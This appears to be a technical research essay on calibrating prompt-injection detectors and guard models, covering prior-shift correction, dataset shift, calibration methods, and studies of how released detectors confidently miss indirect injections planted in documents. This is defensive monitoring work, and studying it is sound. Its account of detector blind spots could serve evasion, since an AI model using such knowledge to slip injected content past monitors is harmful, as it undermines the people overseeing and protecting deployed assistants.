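| Multiply the uncorrected posterior odds | 99 × 99 = 9,801 | 99.99% |
| Multiply the corrected posterior odds | (99/999)² = 0.0098 | 1.0% |
| Average the corrected probabilities | 0.099 | 9.0% |

Multiplying the corrected odds counts the deployment odds twice, so two detectors that each raised the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 9.0% appear together to raise it to only about 1%. Multiplying the uncorrected odds counts the training odds twice. This has no effect when the training odds are 1:1, so the error in the table comes from leaving out the deployment odds. For detectors trained at 1:9, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99, which is a likelihood ratio of 891 times the training odds of 1/9. The product of two such odds therefore contains a factor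 of 1/81. An operator who corrects the product as if it came from one detector will remove only one of the two factors of 1/9 and get odds of 88 instead of 795.

Real detectors are seldom fully independent. If the second detector is a copy of the first, its output adds nothing and the probability stays at 9.0%. In general, the second factor has to be the likelihood ratio for the second output given the first. Take two detectors that each flag 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs. If they are independent within each class, an input that both flag has a ratio of 18 × 18 = 324 and a 24% chance of being an attack. But suppose both tend to flag the same harmless texts, such as articles about prompt injection, so that the second detector flags half of the benign inputs that the first one flags. If it still flags 90% of the attacks that the first one flags, its flag contributes a ratio of only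 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The combined ratio is then 32, and the probability is 3.1%. Developers should measure this overlap on labelled inputs held out of training before they multiply the ratios.

Negroni and colleagues trained five small detectors, each for one flaw that speech synthesis tends to leave, such as unnatural jumps in pitch, and converted each detector's output into a log-likelihood-ratio. On a standard test set, adding up the five ratios gave a Cllr of 0.638, taking only the largest gave 0.855, and using a small network that learned to weight the detectors gave 0.907. The network's weights had to sum to 1, so it could only average the evidence, which may be why it did so poorly. Adding the ratios worked only with suitable calibration data. When the team calibrated the detectors on recordings they had doctored to imitate the flaws, instead of on a shared pool of actual synthetic speech,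 Cllr was above 1.

Adding evidence piece by piece also lets an operator stop early. Good described this for factory inspection, where each item that passes or fails shifts the weight of evidence about the whole batch. The inspector stops once the total reaches an upper or lower limit. An operator could run a detector that needs little compute on every input, and a slower one that needs more compute only on inputs whose total is still between the limits.

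### People misread ratios

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people without training understand forensic evidence. Many of the experiments asked people for the odds of guilt before and after they heard the expert, then divided the second figure by the first to find the ratio people had in effect used, which is the same division that removes the training odds from a score. When the expert gave a likelihood ratio of one million, the median ratio people used was often below ten. Explaining likelihood ratios hardly helped. In one experiment with videotaped testimony, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation updated their odds by the stated ratio, compared with 2 of 272 who heard none. The counts exclude people who started from even odds, because their answers could be right by accident.

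The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. Someone who commits it hears that the evidence is "99 times more likely if he is guilty" and concludes that the odds of guilt are 99 to 1. In the same experiment, 13% of those who heard the explanation and 17% of the others gave answers that fit the fallacy. An operator makes the same mistake by reading a raw score of 0.99 from a detector trained at 1:1 as a 99% chance of an attack.

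This is a good reason not to show bare ratios to the people who review alerts, but the detector should still compute them. A juror has to do the multiplication in their head, whereas an operator's software can do it and display the probability at the current attack rate. The ratio can stay in the logs, where another program can combine it with a new attack rate or a second detector's output.

### One ratio for many kinds of attack

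The law of likelihood works best for simple hypotheses, which fix the probability of every observation. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) objects that the law's defenders generally restrict it to these, which leaves out much of what scientists want to test. "This coin is fair" is a simple hypothesis, but "this input is an attack" isn't, because an attack may be a plain-language instruction, an encoded string or a forged system message, and each makes different inputs probable.

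Good showed in 1950 how to handle a composite hypothesis of this kind. If a share w₁ of attacks are of the first kind, w₂ of the second and so on, and LR₁, LR₂ and so on are the ratios for each kind against benign inputs, then

$$LR = w_1 LR_1 + w_2 LR_2 + \dots$$

Suppose an input contains an encoded string, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 200 for encoded attacks and 1 for plain-language attacks. If 10% of attacks are encoded, its overall ratio is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9. If half are encoded, its overall ratio is 100.5.

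The weights are also prior probabilities, of each kind of attack given that an attack occurs. Dividing by the training odds removes the effect of how many attacks the developers included, but not the effect of which kinds they chose. The detector's ratio therefore still depends on these priors, and a change in the mix of attacks can make it wrong even when the attack rate is known exactly. Developers who expect the mix to change can have the detector report a separate ratio for each kind of attack and let the operator supply the weights.

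### An estimate or a judgement?

Forensic statisticians also disagree about what a likelihood ratio is. Morrison and Enzinger (2016), in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, treat it as an estimate, made from a sample, of a true but unknown value, so the expert should measure and report its margin of error. Slooten and Berger (2017), in *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"*, reply that the ratio is a single number that sums up what the expert knows now. They argue that it should not be given a margin of error because scarce data already pull it towards 1.

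Their example concerns an offender in an American city who spells "colour" the British way, as does the suspect. One expert assumes that everyone of British origin uses this spelling and nobody else does, and finds 98 such people in a database of 9,997. Another makes no such assumption and has only 497 writing samples, three of which contain the spelling. Both experts arrive at a ratio of 100. If each then adds 100 new records, in which zero to four people use the spelling, the first expert's ratio will end up between 97 and 101, and the second's between 67 and 120. Morrison and Enzinger treat this spread as uncertainty about the ratio and think the court should be told about it. Slooten and Berger use it to decide whether collecting more data is worthwhile, and hold that the second expert's ratio is 100 until the data arrive.

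The two positions differ little for an operator, because the threshold rule needs one number and an operator can get it under either. Slooten and Berger also want experts to disclose their data, model and assumptions, so an operator could see, for example, that a ratio rests on three benign examples. Relying on judgement alone is riskier. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features are and were off by 20 percentage points on average. A developer can check the quality of the ratios by computing Cllr on fresh labelled inputs.

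## Under what conditions is the correction exactly right?

The corrected score is the exact probability of an attack if all of the following are true:

- Deployed attacks look like the attacks in training, deployed benign inputs look like the benign ones in training, and only the proportions differ (label shift).
- The developers selected training examples by class alone. They may have kept every attack and one benign input in 999, but they didn't choose among the benign inputs by content.
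- The scores are calibrated at the training ratio.
- The operator knows the deployment odds.
- Any input that can occur in deployment, as an attack or as a benign input, could also have occurred in training with the same label.

The derivation shows what each condition does. For an input x with score s,

$$\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(\text{attack} \mid x)}{P_{\text{dep}}(\text{benign} \mid x)} = \frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x \mid \text{attack})}{P_{\text{dep}}(x \mid \text{benign})} \times \text{deployment odds}$$

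$$= \frac{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid \text{attack})}{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid \text{benign})} \times \text{deployment odds}$$

$$= \frac{s}{1-s} \div \text{training odds} \times \text{deployment odds}$$

The top line is Bayes' rule, which holds in any population, but it gives the operator the correct probability only if the deployment odds are right. If the true attack rate is one in 100 and the operator assumes one in 1,000, an input with a likelihood ratio of 99 is assigned a 9.0% probability of being an attack instead of 50%.

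The middle line puts training frequencies in place of deployment frequencies. This step relies on label shift and on how the developers selected their examples. In *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, Tasche (2022) showed that selection multiplies an input's frequency within its class by the chance that the developers kept that input, divided by the average chance for the class. If they select by class alone, the two chances are equal and the frequency doesn't change. But suppose 1% of benign traffic consists of articles about prompt injection, and the developers keep all of these and one in 100 of the other benign inputs. The average chance is then 1.99%, so the articles are about 50 times too common among the benign examples, and their likelihood ratios are about one-fiftieth of what they should be. The ratios of all other inputs are about twice what they should be.

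The middle line also needs the training frequencies to exist. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that under strict label shift, it is enough for the training data to contain both classes, because any input that can occur in a class in deployment can then also occur in training. Without label shift, an attack might arrive in a language that never occurs in training. The detector would still output a score, but no training example would have determined it. Tasche notes that an input can also be possible in training but so rare that it is effectively impossible.

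The last line holds only if the scores are calibrated. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proves a limit on how much the correction can magnify a calibration error. For a detector trained at 1:1 and deployed at one attack per 1,000 inputs, this limit is a factor of almost 2,000, which is too large to guarantee much.

### Only the ratio has to stay the same

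The middle line of the derivation replaces one likelihood ratio with another. The numerators and denominators don't have to match separately. Suppose an assistant reads emails, chat messages and calendar entries, and a very crude detector looks only at which of the three an input is:

| | Emails | Chat messages | Calendar entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in training | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Benign inputs in training | 10% | 50% | 40% |
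| Attacks in deployment | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Benign inputs in deployment | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio in both | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Chat messages have become rarer by the same factor in both classes, and emails and calendar entries more common by the same factor in both. This isn't label shift, because neither class looks the way it did in training, but the density ratios between the classes are unchanged, so the correction is still exact. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, named this wider condition "invariant density ratio".

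For a simple detector, requiring the likelihood ratios to stay the same is only slightly looser than requiring the shares within each class to stay the same, because those shares must add up to 100%. If a detector can only flag or not flag, and the likelihood ratios of both outcomes stay the same, then its true- and false-positive rates must also stay the same, unless both ratios are 1.

### When stable scores are enough

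The same derivation works with the score in place of the input, provided the distribution of scores within each class stays stable. The result is then the share of attacks among all deployed inputs with a given score. Podkopaev and Ramdas proved this for scores sorted into bins.

They illustrated the correction on simulated data with two overlapping classes, equally common in training but split 80 to 20 in deployment. The uncorrected probabilities were clearly off, but the correction made them almost perfectly calibrated, even when the class shares in deployment were only estimates.

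Stable scores, meaning scores that keep their distribution within each class, are a weaker condition than label shift, which requires the same of the inputs. Lipton and colleagues showed that label shift guarantees stable scores for any fixed classifier, but scores can also be stable without it. If attackers switch from English to French and the detector scores both languages alike, the inputs change but the scores don't. Both conditions are assumptions about deployment, and Abbasi and colleagues assume stable scores in their precision figures. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives stable scores from label shift and adds that this is not an empirical claim.

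A probability can be right on average for all inputs with the same score but wrong for particular ones. If it is right for the score, it is also right for each input when the score captures all the information in the input about its class, in both training and deployment. In that case, if the distribution of scores within each class is the same in training and deployment, so is the likelihood ratio at each input.

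### Covariate shift: the web-page example

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs (the covariates) changes while the probability of an attack given the input stays fixed. The attack rate can fall as far as under label shift, but a calibrated detector needs no correction.

Suppose that 50% of web pages contain an attack and 1% of internal documents do, and that this is equally true in training and deployment. The detector looks only at which kind of input it has. Half of the training inputs are web pages, so the attack rate in training is (50% + 1%)/2 = 25.5%. In deployment only 1% of inputs are web pages, and the attack rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.49%. An operator who sees the rate drop from 25.5% to 1.49% might well reach for the correction, with these results:

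| | Web page | Internal document |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 50% | 1% |
| True probability in deployment | 50% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio in training | 2.9 | 0.030 |
| Likelihood ratio in deployment | 66 | 0.67 |
| Probability after the correction | 4.2% | 0.04% |

The raw scores were right, and the correction made them wrong by a factor of more than ten because the likelihood ratios had changed. A web page was only weak evidence of an attack in training, where a third of benign inputs were web pages, but it is strong evidence in deployment, where hardly any benign inputs are.

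The operator could have caught this without labelling any inputs. Over a million inputs, the corrected probabilities add up to about 865 attacks, but an attack rate of 1.49% would give 14,900. The share of web pages rules out label shift. In training, web pages made up 98% of attacks and 34% of benign inputs. Under label shift, their share of all inputs in deployment would have to lie between those two figures, whatever the attack rate, but it is only 1%.

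Label shift and covariate shift generally exclude each other. If the attack rate changes, an ambiguous input's likelihood ratio and its probability of being an attack can't both stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an exception for cases where the input determines the class. The true probability is then 0 or 1, and the correction doesn't change either value. So the choice between the two assumptions matters for ambiguous inputs, which are where an operator most needs a probability.

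Even under covariate shift, raw scores can be off because a model fitted to limited data tends to fit best where it had many examples, and deployment may contain many inputs that were rare in training. Correcting this error requires a better fit on those inputs, which dividing by the training odds does not provide.

### Factorizable joint shift

Sometimes both the classes and the inputs are out of proportion. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, give the example of predicting people's health from their wealth with data from a hospital. Hospitals see too many sick people, and in this example also too many rich ones. The authors call a shift factorizable if the change in frequency of each combination of input and class is a product of two factors:

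$$\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x, \text{class})}{P_{\text{train}}(x, \text{class})} = U(x) \times V(\text{class})$$

Label shift is the special case where U is 1 for every input, and covariate shift is the special case where V is 1 for both classes.

On artificial data built like the hospital example, methods that assume only one of the two shifts did not reduce the error. A model trained on the hospital data without correction had an average error (negative log-likelihood) of 0.765, compared with 0.773 when assuming label shift and 0.771 when assuming covariate shift. The paper's own method, which estimates both factors, got 0.626, close to the 0.600 of a model trained on the whole population.

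He and colleagues described the two biases as statistically independent. Tasche disagreed in 2022, and his description is more useful here. Under factorizable joint shift, the likelihood ratio of every input changes by the same constant, ϱ. The correction then becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \varrho \times \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{deployment odds}}{\text{training odds}}$$

To find ϱ, the operator runs the detector on an unlabeled sample of deployed inputs and adjusts ϱ until the corrected probabilities average to the known attack rate. With two classes, only one value of ϱ works, unless the scores carry no information.

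In the web-page example, the solution is ϱ = 22.6, which is the training odds divided by the deployment odds. It exactly cancels the rest of the correction and restores the probabilities of 50% and 1%. Under label shift, ϱ is 1 and the formula is the ordinary correction. Other values can describe a mixture of label shift and covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026), which builds on work by Dong and colleagues, shows that any shift in this family amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

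One reason not to always include ϱ is that doing so depends on knowing the attack rate. If the operator doesn't know the rate, many pairs of rate and ϱ fit the same unlabelled inputs, and the inputs don't determine which pair is right. With ϱ fixed at 1, the operator can at least estimate the rate from the inputs.

The other reason is that a correct average doesn't guarantee correct individual probabilities. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared eight methods on an invented credit portfolio with 17 rating grades. The default rate was 1% in training and 5% in the new portfolio. The ordinary correction gave an average probability of 6.0%, a sign that the shift wasn't label shift. Including ϱ brought the average to 5.0%, but so did several other methods, and their probabilities for each grade differed. The probabilities obtained with ϱ also implied an AUROC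 of 0.932, up from 0.802 in training, so they could be right only if the ratings had become much better at distinguishing borrowers who default from those who don't. An operator who sees a jump like that should doubt the assumption behind it.

A single constant also can't correct for a shift that makes some inputs stronger evidence of an attack and others weaker, as when attackers switch from encoded strings to plain language.

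### Does the class produce the input?

Unlabelled data can rule out label shift, as in the web-page example, but can't confirm it. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, suggest considering whether the class causes the input or the input causes the class. In their example of handwritten digit recognition, a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image, so the class causes the input. If people start writing more 7s, that is no reason for their 7s to look different. Label shift is therefore the natural assumption when the class causes the input. When the input causes the class, the natural assumption is covariate shift, because a change in how often each input occurs is no reason for its effect on the class to change.

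In diagnosis, as in digit recognition, the label causes the input, because diseases cause symptoms. Lipton and colleagues imagine a program that predicts pneumonia from a cough alone. During an epidemic, pneumonia causes coughs as often as it did before, but a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia. A program that kept its old probabilities would underestimate that likelihood.

An attacker who writes a prompt injection fits this pattern because the decision to attack produces the text. If fewer people decide to attack, the remaining attacks can look the same as before, and the correction is appropriate.

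A risky context is different because it exists before the attack and helps cause it. A public web page, unlike an internal document, is open to anyone who wants to plant instructions in it. If an assistant starts reading fewer web pages, the attack rate falls, but each remaining page is as likely to contain an attack as before.

Many detectors face both at once, because an input has a text and a source. The operator can then take the likelihood ratio from the text and the prior odds from the source. Suppose the detector whose flags have a likelihood ratio of 18 reads only the text and has the same true- and false-positive rates on web pages as on internal documents. The probability of an attack after a flag is then 95% for a web page, where the prior odds are 1:1, and 15% for an internal document, where they are 1:99.

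An operator who used the overall attack rate of 1.49% would get 21% for both the web pages and the documents. That figure is correct for flagged inputs as a whole, because the distribution of flags within each class is stable, but it is far too low for the web pages and somewhat too high for the documents.

The causal argument is weaker for attackers than for diseases. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that how a cause works is independent of how common it is, which they find plausible for a mechanism of nature that isn't affected by what we feed into it. But a free tool that writes prompt injections would make attacks more common and also change what they look like, and a new defence could make them rarer and change them too. Detectors can be very sensitive to such changes. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), two versions of the detector Prompt-Guard-2, with thresholds set on data from direct attacks,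 missed 69% and 97% of a set of indirect attacks.

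## What if the detector's scores are not accurate probabilities to begin with?

Many detectors are overconfident, meaning their scores lie closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justifies. Dividing the odds implied by such a score by the training odds leaves the entire error in the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a detector trained at 1:1 gives an input log-odds of 4 when 2 would be right. Its probability is then 98.2% instead of 88.1%, which is too high by about a tenth. The likelihood ratio is e⁴, or 55, instead of e², or 7.4, so at one attack per 1,000 inputs the corrected probability is 5.2% instead of 0.7%, which is too high by a factor of seven.

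If the training odds are 1:1 and the detector doubles all its log-odds, it squares every ratio, so a true ratio of 55 becomes about 3,000. With other training odds, even inputs that carry no evidence get a wrong ratio. A detector trained at 1:9 should give odds of 1/9 for such an input. If it doubles the log-odds, it gives odds of 1/81, and dividing by the training odds of 1/9 leaves a ratio of 1/9 instead of 1.

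Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found overconfidence in guard models, which are language models that developers have trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is harmful. They tested nine of them and reported the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

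$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin, and acc_b is the share of its predictions that are correct. The best model on prompts, WildGuard, had an average calibration error of 14.4%. On prompts that used jailbreaks, it classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Some of this error may come from the mix of classes, because the benchmarks contain very different shares of harmful prompts.

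### Calibrate first, then shift

Developers can repair the scores by running the detector on labelled examples held out of training and learning how to convert its scores into accurate probabilities. They need to know the ratio of attacks to benign inputs in the held-out set. The operator should adjust the probabilities to the deployment odds only after this conversion.

Calibrating before shifting gives a different answer from shifting first. In the example above, calibration halves the log-odds from 4 to 2, and subtracting 6.91 for the shift from 1:1 to 1:999 gives −4.91, or a probability of 0.7%. Shifting first gives −2.91, which calibration then halves to −1.45, or 19%. This order also halves the shift, which is equivalent to assuming that one input in 33 is an attack instead of one in 1,000.

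Several calibration methods fit a straight line in log-odds:

$$\text{calibrated log-odds} = a \times \text{detector's log-odds} + b$$

Temperature scaling fits only a, with b fixed at 0. In the example, a is 1/2, which means a temperature of 2. The prior-shift correction instead changes b and leaves a at 1. Platt scaling fits both a and b by logistic regression, with the labels as the outcome. Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with the step function that comes closest to the labels without ever falling as the score rises. Its algorithm goes through the examples in order of score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has the smaller share of attacks.

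The calibration method affects which odds to divide by. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fit the scores to the mix of classes in the held-out set, so the operator should divide by that set's odds. If developers train a detector at 1:1 but calibrate it on 500 attacks and 4,500 benign inputs, the operator should divide by 1/9. Dividing by 1 would make every likelihood ratio a ninth of its correct value. Temperature scaling has no term b to adjust for a new mix, so its held-out set should have the same ratio of attacks to benign inputs as the training data.

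### Calibration after undersampling

When developers discard benign examples to balance the data, the undersampling formula is exact if the resulting detector's probabilities are accurate for the balanced set. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) examined how well the formula and its alternatives work when those probabilities are less accurate.

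They first proved that the usual form of Platt scaling can't correct even a perfect detector after undersampling. John Platt designed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number, but developers often feed it a probability s:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 s$$

When s rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the right-hand side barely changes, although the log-odds should rise by 4.6. The method therefore gives far too low a probability to the inputs that are most likely to be attacks. Using the log-odds of s as the input, instead of s itself, solves the problem. For a perfect detector, the fitted line then matches the undersampling formula, with a slope of 1 and an intercept equal to the logarithm of the share of benign examples that the developers kept.

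Phelps and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew every true probability. They invented four detectors for balanced samples and calibrated each with a million examples in their natural proportions. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) for a population with an average probability of 2.1%.

| Detector's scores on the balanced sample | Undersampling formula | Platt on probability | Platt on log-odds | Platt on log-odds, with a curve | Isotonic regression |
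|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Too close to 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Too close to 0 or 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Accurate apart from random noise | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

For the overconfident detector, the formula was typically off by 5.7 percentage points when the average probability was 2.1%. Platt scaling on the probability did best for the detector whose scores were too close to 0.5, because its errors happened to have the shape that the method assumes. Isotonic regression gave the same result for the first three detectors because it uses only the order of the scores, and all three ranked the inputs identically. When the scores had random noise, no method did much better than another, because calibration can't restore a ranking lost to noise.

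The version "with a curve" replaces the straight line with a smooth curve (a generalised additive model). Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting it on log-odds when there is no particular reason to expect scores that are too close to 0.5, but it needs plenty of data. With 100,000 calibration examples and an average probability of 0.22%, or about 220 positives, its error for the accurate detector was two and a half times that of the straight line.

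The formula did much better on real data. The team took 38,500 records, 7% of them positive, and discarded nine in ten negatives from the training set before training a small neural network to recognise a type of forest. The formula's summed log loss (lower is better) was 500, compared with 493 for Platt scaling on log-odds, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for Platt scaling on the probability. The network was small and training stopped when it no longer improved on validation data, so its scores may not have been very overconfident.

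Tree models are harder to correct. Phelps and colleagues used random forests to predict wildfires in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training records (one for each 10 km square and day) contained a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the records without fires, varied how many predictors a tree could consider at each split, and applied the undersampling formula. Neither choice should affect the expected number of fires, but the highest predicted number was more than 40% above the lowest.

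The most extreme scores are part of the explanation. Trees that can choose among more predictors resemble each other more, so their average vote is closer to 0 or 1. The two simulated forests differed only in the number of predictors, and their highest scores, 0.984 and 0.952, ended up far apart after the correction. Their average scores were almost the same before the correction but differed by 4.9% afterwards.

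The trees can also be biased. Single decision trees fitted to simulated data overestimated the number of positives by up to 23%, and the bias was close to zero only when the classes were balanced. Many earlier studies reported the opposite bias, towards the majority class. The wildfire results also changed when the team switched to another software package or removed four predictors, so a developer can't predict the direction of the error. Phelps and colleagues advise against using the formula for forests and suggest methods that learn the error from data, but they did not test them on forests.

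### Resampling with artificial attacks

Some developers balance their data by adding attacks instead of discarding benign examples. A popular method, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between nearby real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared SMOTE with undersampling on five public data sets, using random forests and gradient boosting (another way of combining trees) with ten random seeds each. In these data sets, the larger class was between 1.9 and 70 times the size of the smaller.

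The average calibration error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the data set with a ratio of 70:1, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the size of the training set, which shrank to about 50 examples, because a forest trained on another balanced sample of that size had about the same error (0.397). But because that sample was also balanced, its forest had learned the same wrong prior, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the sample size. A wrong prior alone could produce an error this large, since a model that gave every input a score of 0.5 would have an error of 0.486 on these data. Liu did not try the prior-shift correction on the undersampled models, which would have shown how much of the error it removes.

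When Liu tried the correction on the SMOTE models with gradient boosting, the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression on held-out data cut it to 0.026. Liu attributes the failure to SMOTE's interpolation, which changes what the rarer class looks like, so the training and deployment data differ in more than their class proportions.

A second reason is probably that the SMOTE models' effective training odds stayed closer to the original odds than to 1:1. On a census data set, both methods balanced the classes, but the average error was 0.123 after undersampling and only 0.024 after SMOTE. If the SMOTE models had fully absorbed the 1:1 ratio, their scores should also have been far too high. Dividing by 1:1 therefore probably corrected for an error that was mostly absent. On this data set, the correction more than doubled the boosted model's calibration error, from 0.035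 to 0.082. Developers who use artificial attacks should check the scores on real held-out examples before dividing by the training ratio.

### Calibrating where the threshold will be

A straight line can't fit the whole range of scores equally well, so developers have to decide where accuracy matters most. When attacks are rare, accuracy usually matters most at high likelihood ratios. For example, if one input in 1,000 is an attack and a missed attack is as bad as a false alarm, only inputs with a ratio above 999 should raise an alarm.

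Prior-weighted logistic regression, a standard method in speaker recognition, lets developers make this choice. It fits the log-likelihood-ratio directly as a straight line in the score, ℓ = As + B. During fitting, the developers pick an artificial attack rate π, compute each probability from ℓ plus the log-odds of π, and give the attacks a total weight of π and the benign inputs a total weight of 1−π. Because the prior is added separately, ℓ is already a log-likelihood-ratio, and the developers don't have to divide by the training odds afterwards. With π = 0.5, the loss is Cllr up to a constant factor. A smaller π shifts the emphasis to higher thresholds.

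Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, asked whether another loss would do this better. A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The two losses differ in how much weight they give errors at each threshold.

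Brümmer and Doddington calibrated one speaker recogniser on about 120 million comparisons and tested it on about 80 million others. They measured the loss from its decisions at likelihood-ratio thresholds of about 99 and 1,000. Calibrating with the Brier score or a second rule that favours high thresholds gave lower losses than logistic regression and was less sensitive to the choice of π, but calibration was worse at low thresholds. They warn that the advantage may not hold for small calibration sets, other recognisers or other thresholds. A developer with only a few hundred attacks has good reason to stay with cross-entropy, which gives weight to a wider range of thresholds and is less prone to overfitting.

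### Confident misses and the pooled error

A detector can have a low calibration error and still give most attacks a score near zero. *Confidently Wrong* reports this for three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the larger and smaller versions of Prompt-Guard-2. The study set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in a collection of direct attacks, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The attacks that the detectors missed had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, which a user would read as near-certainty that the input was safe. Any missed attack had to have a low score because the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, but the averages were still two to thirty times lower than the thresholds.

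The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an expected calibration error of 0.062 on a set of 60 indirect attacks (scams and misinformation planted in documents) and 778 benign documents. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907. The pooled error is still low because attacks make up only 7.2% of the set. A program that gave every input a score of 0 would have a pooled error of 0.072, hardly worse than the detector's.

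The rarer attacks are, the less their scores can affect the pooled error. *Confidently Wrong* proves that m confidently missed attacks among N inputs can add at most m/N to that error. If a detector confidently misses all 1,000 attacks in a million inputs, they add at most 0.001.

The error on attacks alone can be high even when the scores are accurate, because it is the average distance of the attacks' scores from 1, and that distance should be large when attacks are rare. For example, at one attack per 1,000 inputs, the detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs has corrected scores of 1.8% for flagged inputs and 0.01% for the rest. These scores are perfectly calibrated, yet their error on attacks alone is 0.98. An error of 0.907 therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

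Likelihood ratios give a fairer test. In the direct-attack collection, 53% of the attacks and 99% of the benign prompts scored below the larger Prompt-Guard-2's threshold of 0.004. The true ratio for a score in that range is 0.53/0.99, or about 0.54, which is very weak evidence that a prompt is safe. If the detector's training odds were 1:1, a score below 0.004 would imply a ratio below about 0.004, overstating the evidence more than a hundredfold. Cllr reveals such errors at any attack rate.

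Calibration can repair the ratio only if the scores rank attacks above benign inputs. On indirect attacks that try to change how a model responds, for instance by making it answer in another language, the three detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Even with new thresholds set on the benign documents, they missed at least 96% of these attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. *Confidently Wrong* also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by asking it whether each input contained a prompt injection and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". At its old threshold it missed 80% of the same attacks, but its AUROC was 0.91. Calibration can fix scores like these, which are on the wrong scale but in a useful order.

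### What to divide by when there is no training ratio

For a prompted model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the divisor has to be the prior implicit in its answers. Several methods try to estimate it.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) suggested testing the model on content-free inputs. In its film review example, a model rated the text "N/A" as positive with a probability of 61.8%. The method averages the model's outputs for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word, then adjusts the model's scores so that this average is equal for every class. According to *RBCorr* (2026), this adjustment divides each class's probability by its average probability on the content-free inputs. For two classes, this is the same as dividing the posterior odds by the odds on the content-free inputs.

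Bayes' rule justifies the division if the input is no evidence either way, because its posterior odds then equal the prior odds. Suppose a model assigns "N/A" a 30% chance of being an attack (odds of 0.43) and a suspicious email a 90% chance (odds of 9). The email's likelihood ratio is then 9/0.43 = 21, and at one attack per 1,000 inputs, it has a 2.1% chance of being an attack.

But an empty text is good evidence that there is no attack. If the model's odds on "N/A" reflect this, they will be lower than its prior odds, and dividing by them will make every ratio too high. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure in a task where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model favours "yes", apparently because the two texts match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with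 random words drawn from the unlabelled inputs, which at least resemble the real texts in vocabulary and length. *Batch Calibration* found that this variant failed on the same task.

The simple method has worked fairly well for guard models. Liu, Huang and colleagues found it very effective for judging prompts, while temperature scaling did better for judging replies. The main advantage of the simple method is that it needs no labelled data.

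Turing's result about average ratios gives another way to estimate the model's prior odds. The likelihood ratio averages 1 over benign inputs, so their posterior odds must average to the prior odds. An operator could run the model on known benign inputs and average the odds (rather than the probabilities). This works only if the model combines evidence with its prior as Bayes' rule requires, and a few benign inputs with very high scores can dominate the average.

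A more direct approach is to ask the model for its prior. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did this while studying sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They asked models how likely an outcome was, such as whether two people would reach a deal, and then asked again after giving them a piece of evidence. Where they knew the true outcomes, they calibrated the first answers by isotonic regression and carried the change over to the second:

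$$\text{new posterior odds} = \text{stated posterior odds} \times \frac{\text{calibrated prior odds}}{\text{stated prior odds}}$$

This is Saerens and colleagues' correction, with the model's stated prior instead of the training odds. To test it, the team also asked the model for the probability of the evidence given each outcome, and measured how far the model's posterior was from the one Bayes' rule gives. Calibrating the priors alone widened this gap, but adjusting the posteriors as well narrowed it.

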